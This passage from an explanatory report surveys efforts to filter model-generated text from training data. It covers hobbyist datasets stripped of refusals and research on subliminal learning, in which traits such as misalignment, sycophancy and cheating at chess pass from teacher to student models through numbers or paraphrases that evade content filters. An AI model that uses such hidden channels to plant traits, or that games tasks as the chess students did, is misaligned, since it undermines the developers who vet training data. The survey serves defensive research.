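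The WildChat result is harder to interpret. A GPT-4 model judges the answers in AlpacaEval, so removing GPT-4's answers from the training data might lower the score partly by making the trained model's style less like the judge's. The developers also removed the users' questions. To isolate the effect of the answers, they would have to keep the questions and have people answer them.

Some hobbyists deleted refusals on purpose. ShareGPT was a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. *Tulu 3* notes that later work mainly used a community copy called "ShareGPT Vicuna unfiltered". One version of this copy leaves out answers containing "I'm sorry, but", so that models trained on the rest would refuse less. Nous Research also removed refusals from the data for its Hermes 3 models.

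In the Tulu 3 developers' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 3 averaged 57.9 for safety, while Meta's chat version of the same Llama 3.1 base model scored 76.5. Their fine-tuning differed in many other ways, so the missing refusals may explain only part of the gap. The Tulu 3 run without safety data is a cleaner comparison, and it also suggests that such data makes a large difference. The model trained without safety data still scored 74.7, close to the 75.2 of Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, so it must have learned some safe behaviour from the remaining examples or from pretraining.

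*Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares targeted removal with random removal, a control that the Tulu 3 comparisons lack. It traced unsafe behaviour back to training examples and removed the ones responsible to make a dataset called SafeTulu. For the small model Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of one automated attack on its safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37.0% with SafeTulu, but rose to 52.0% after random removal. The rate was almost unchanged, at 47.3%, when a language model judged which examples to remove.

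The model's IFEval score rose from 37.2 to 46.1 with SafeTulu and to 45.2 with random removal. Because the two gains were similar and the baseline score was very uncertain, the increase is weak evidence that removing harmful examples improves ability. SafeTulu's examples were selected for their effect on safety, so the experiment doesn't test whether it matters who wrote them.

### Deleting the phrase and deleting the text

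A developer could train a model on 10,000 answers from Claude after replacing every "Claude" with the new model's name. The new model would learn the right name, but it would still learn from Claude's explanations, opinions and choices about what to refuse. Deleting only the answers that mention Claude would have a similar result, because most answers don't mention Claude by name.

The hobbyists' copies of ShareGPT have the same limitation. Deleting refusals may make a model more compliant, but the remaining answers still come from ChatGPT and can teach its style.

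*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when Kimi K3 was asked directly who it was on July 17, 2026, it gave the name Claude in 4 of 10 runs. Three days later it answered Kimi in all 10 runs, and none of 40 further answers named Claude. The paper suggests that Moonshot changed how it serves the model. If so, K3 stopped calling itself Claude without any change to what it had learned from its training data.

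The evidence may also be harder to find in newer versions of a model. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, embedded questions about identity in stories, images and unrelated tasks. Wrong names were much rarer in the newer of two Kimi versions, and likewise for Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible reason but haven't tested it. A fall in wrong names could therefore mean that a developer removed another model's answers from the training data, or taught the model to give the right name despite them.

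A model can also call itself by another model's name without writing much like that model. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of responses. Kimi K3 did so in 11%, whether or not the researchers told it that it was Claude. Telling GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, that it was Claude raised its rate from 12% to 42%.

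Besides changing GLM's style, the instruction cut its rate of lying from over 60% to 22% in scenarios that rewarded lying. But other assistant names, and even a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, lowered the rate to 20–40%, so most of the drop had little to do with Claude.

To separate the two kinds of removal, researchers could fine-tune the same base model on four versions of a dataset. The first would be unchanged, the second would have only the names replaced, the third would omit only the answers with revealing phrases, and the fourth would have a human answer to the same prompt in place of every generated one. As a control for the third version, they could delete a matched random set of answers. They could then measure how often the model gives the wrong name for itself, how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests, and how often a classifier attributes its writing to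 the original source. If only the fourth version changed the style, the phrase filters would have hidden the source of the remaining answers without removing its influence on the model's writing.

Revealing phrases are more useful for finding other generated text from the same source than for filtering individual answers. Suppose a worker submits 100 chatbot answers, each with a 2% chance of containing a phrase such as "as a large language model". There is an 87% chance that at least one answer contains such a phrase, but deleting only the answers that do would leave about 98 of the 100 in the data. The OpenAssistant organisers instead banned users they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted those users' contributions. A developer who strips the phrases before checking where the answers came from loses the easiest way to identify such users.

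## Whether removal stops hidden traits from passing between models

If a developer deletes a chatbot's name from its answers, a careful reader could still find the chatbot's style and opinions in the data. Other traits can pass between models without leaving anything a reader could find. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In subliminal learning, as they call it, a model fine-tuned on another model's output acquires a trait that has no visible connection to that output.

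### A preference passed on through numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction, and ask it 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study this training made students choose owls 48 percentage points more often.

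Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teacher models to be broadly misaligned. Students trained on number lists from these teachers became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Traits also passed through computer code and worked maths solutions.

Inspecting the data doesn't reveal the trait. According to Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Cloud and colleagues showed that language models could not work out the favourite animal from the number lists. But small changes to the data can erase the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal.

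The effect also depended on the two models being related. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why the models need the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

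An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a question about numbers is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, so its answer about numbers also becomes 1. The student starts with the same weights of 0 and learns only to give that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to ½. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although nobody trained it on owls. If the student were a different model whose answer was *b* − *a*, learning to give the teacher's answer of 1 would lower *a* to −½ and turn the student against owls.

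The general argument has the same form. Let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* record how much each output changes when each weight changes. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student's error is half the squared difference, a training step of size η changes its weights by Δ<sub>S</sub> = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, and therefore

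$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how this depends on shared initialisation. If the models start from different weights, the teacher's outputs depend on its weights through a different *J*, so the product is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

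The theorem gives the direction of a single step but not its size, and real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pull persists over many steps. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student on images of random noise to copy three teacher outputs that stood for no digit. The student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

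The overlap between the student's training steps and the steps that would have taught it digits was tiny (an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction), but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it still copied the three outputs just as well.

In language models, the hidden instruction seems to act much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. Vectors that could not make the original model prefer an animal did not pass that preference to a student either. A vector taken from one model helped predict that model's number lists much more reliably than those of another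 model, which would explain why traits seldom pass between unrelated models.

### Paraphrases, other tasks and skills

Number lists are rare in training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An automatic judge discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

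Compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher, this raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The increases for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the increase for owls was not statistically significant. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences disparaging them, such as one calling them "vicious bullies".

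In these examples, the teacher supplied the wording but not the ideas, as in much AI-edited text. If the result extends to human drafts, a page written by a person and polished by a model could carry a trait of that model. A filter such as IdeaLens, which screens for generated ideas, would tend to keep such a page. But the study covers one model and only two animals with strong effects, and no person checked how faithful the paraphrases were.

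In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight more kinds of task. Five were lists of words, such as names or minerals. The others were news summaries, reasoning about everyday questions, and maths reasoning, which Cloud and colleagues had used to transmit misalignment. The strength of the effect varied widely. Students trained on news summaries from a teacher with a preference for whales named whales almost 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass through summaries.

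Dubiński and colleagues showed that models can pass on more than simple preferences. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on the answers improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained on number lists, learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. It did so 23.5% of the time, and never when the prompt contained a man's name. A third tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, compared with 10.9% before training. But the French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the finished text on a web page.

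Students do not always pick up their teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. Students of the cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude did make a large difference.

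### The low-rank objection

Most of these experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how many directions the correction can change. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

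In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden traits pass between models because of LoRA. In their tests, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning.

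Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the weak results at low ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank, because low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect as using more lists.

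This refutes the claim that the effect depends on LoRA, although the effect appears with far less data when LoRA is used. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its strength in ordinary training.

Another of Nief and colleagues' objections, that the trait's appearance depends on the prompt, still stands. A student fine-tuned with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 12.9% without any system prompt. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't answer this objection. Egan and colleagues found a similar dependence. Students trained on reasoning showed little of the trait under the standard questions and more when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning.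 This dependence limits how widely a hidden trait affects behaviour, but a safety test unlike the training data could miss the trait.

### Removing the examples responsible

If only some examples carry the trait, a developer might remove those and keep the rest. Training data attribution tries to find them by estimating how each example affects a chosen behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it with three models and three animals for each. Their best attribution method, EK-FAC, approximates the score

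$$\text{influence}(z) = \nabla L(z)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L(q)$$

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is, for example, a question about favourite animals with the answer "dog". Each gradient ∇*L* gives the direction of weight change that most affects the model's error on that text, and *H* adjusts for how sharply the error curves in different directions. A high score means that training on *z* should make the answer "dog" more likely, even if *z* contains only numbers.

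This worked well for dogs with Qwen2.5-3B. The top-ranked 30% of examples produced as strong a preference as the full dataset, and training only on low-ranked examples pushed the preference below its original level. The same method separated the examples less clearly for elephants. With OLMo-3-7B, choosing whole examples made almost no difference except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why the method worked in some cases and failed in others.

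Excluding single tokens from the training loss worked better than dropping whole examples, probably because a few important tokens are scattered over many examples and averaging the scores within an example hides them. In the dog test, the top-ranked 10% of tokens alone produced the full effect. The most reliable way to find these tokens was to compare the teacher with teachers with other favourite animals and mark the places where they would have produced different numbers.

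Neither approach suits a developer who doesn't know what to look for. Attribution requires a question about the trait and a model that already has it, and the comparison requires other versions of the teacher model.

Egan and colleagues edit the model's weights instead of its training data, so they don't need to know what the trait is. They fine-tune copies of a model on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and look for a weight change that all the copies share, which should reflect the trait rather than the task skills. Subtracting that change removed animal preferences without harming performance on the tasks. But they tested the method on only one model, and it requires several datasets that the developer knows came from the same teacher, which a web crawl doesn't provide.

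SALVE, a program by Hu and colleagues, searches for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a hidden instruction to prefer that animal. It was much less reliable when the researchers had created the preference by altering the teacher's activations. A developer could use such a program to decide whether to reject a whole dataset, without finding the examples responsible.

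### Filters on content and filters on origin

A content filter removes text because of its topic or what it expresses. It fails against subliminal learning because the examples contain nothing objectionable, and in the dolphin test even text with the opposite message passed on the preference. An origin filter removes text because a model produced it. If it caught every example from the teacher, the student would have nothing left to learn the trait from.

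Most of the detectors in earlier sections rely on wording to identify a text's origin, so they are of little use on a list of numbers. Provenance records would work better, and developers most often have them for fine-tuning data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits.

Traits pass most readily between related models, so it helps developers to know which model wrote an example. Someone fine-tuning a Qwen model has more reason to worry about answers from another Qwen model than about answers from Claude. Having an unrelated model reword the answers might stop the traits from passing, since the signal is easily disrupted, but the student model would then learn from the rewriter's wording.

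Some hidden influence can pass between unrelated models. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model has a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom. It answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the preference. Feng and colleagues report that students can still acquire the preference even when their base model differs from the teacher's. They also cite follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in the answers, which people and language models could often identify. A better content filter might therefore catch this kind of influence.

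Origin filters can also miss hidden traits because a model can pass on a trait by choosing text it didn't write. Hu and colleagues used one model to score 740,000 existing preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. They kept the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to be sycophantic or, in another test, malicious. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in all five models they tried, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Feng and colleagues passed on a preference for owls with pairs selected from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Even a filter that perfectly detected model-generated text would keep every human-written answer in such a set. To catch this kind of selection, the developer would need a record of how the pairs were chosen.

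### What an imperfect filter leaves

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100,000 examples from a teacher with a hidden trait and 100,000 written by people. The open Pangram model had a sensitivity of 72.5% on unfamiliar English text. A detector with that sensitivity would miss 27,500 of the teacher's examples. If it flagged none of the human-written examples, removing everything it flagged would reduce the teacher's share from 50% to about 22%. The remaining teacher examples would still outnumber the 25,800 lists that gave Feng and colleagues' rank-1 student its strong preference for cats. With a sensitivity of 99%, 1,000 of the teacher's examples would remain, or about 1% of the set.

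Whether those leftovers matter depends on how much the human examples dilute them. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They replaced varying shares of a 10,000-example set with numbers that carried no preference. The student's preference weakened as the biased share fell, and SALVE could name the animal at about the same shares at which the preference was visible. This suggests that partial removal can be enough, and that a developer could check the filtered data by running SALVE on it. But the total stayed at 10,000, so the number of biased examples fell along with their share, and the test can't show which of the two matters.

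*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports that sycophancy passes to the student suddenly, at a threshold, instead of gradually. About 250 number lists from a sycophantic teacher were enough to raise a GPT-2 student's sycophancy rate to about 94%. This is weak evidence for a general threshold, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the judge was a small program that measures how similar sentences are.

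Which examples the detector misses could matter as much as how many it misses. In the dog test, the strongest 30% of examples produced the full effect, so if a detector missed only those, removing the other 70% would not reduce the effect. If its misses were unrelated to the trait, the remaining examples would include both strong and weak ones, and their overall signal would be weaker. Nobody seems to have run a detector of model-generated text on data with a hidden trait and then trained a student on what remained.

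All the language-model experiments fine-tune an existing model, so they provide little evidence about filtering a pretraining corpus. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the new model shares no starting point with the chatbots that wrote pages in the crawl. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass during pretraining, and mixing text from many different models would probably weaken any one model's signal further.

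The risk is clearer when a developer continues training an existing model on large amounts of synthetic text, as the Olmo 3 developers did in midtraining. If a related model wrote the text, the finding that full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples passes on a preference is relevant, because midtraining also updates all the weights and can use far more data. The developer usually knows which model wrote the text, though, and can leave it out without a detector.
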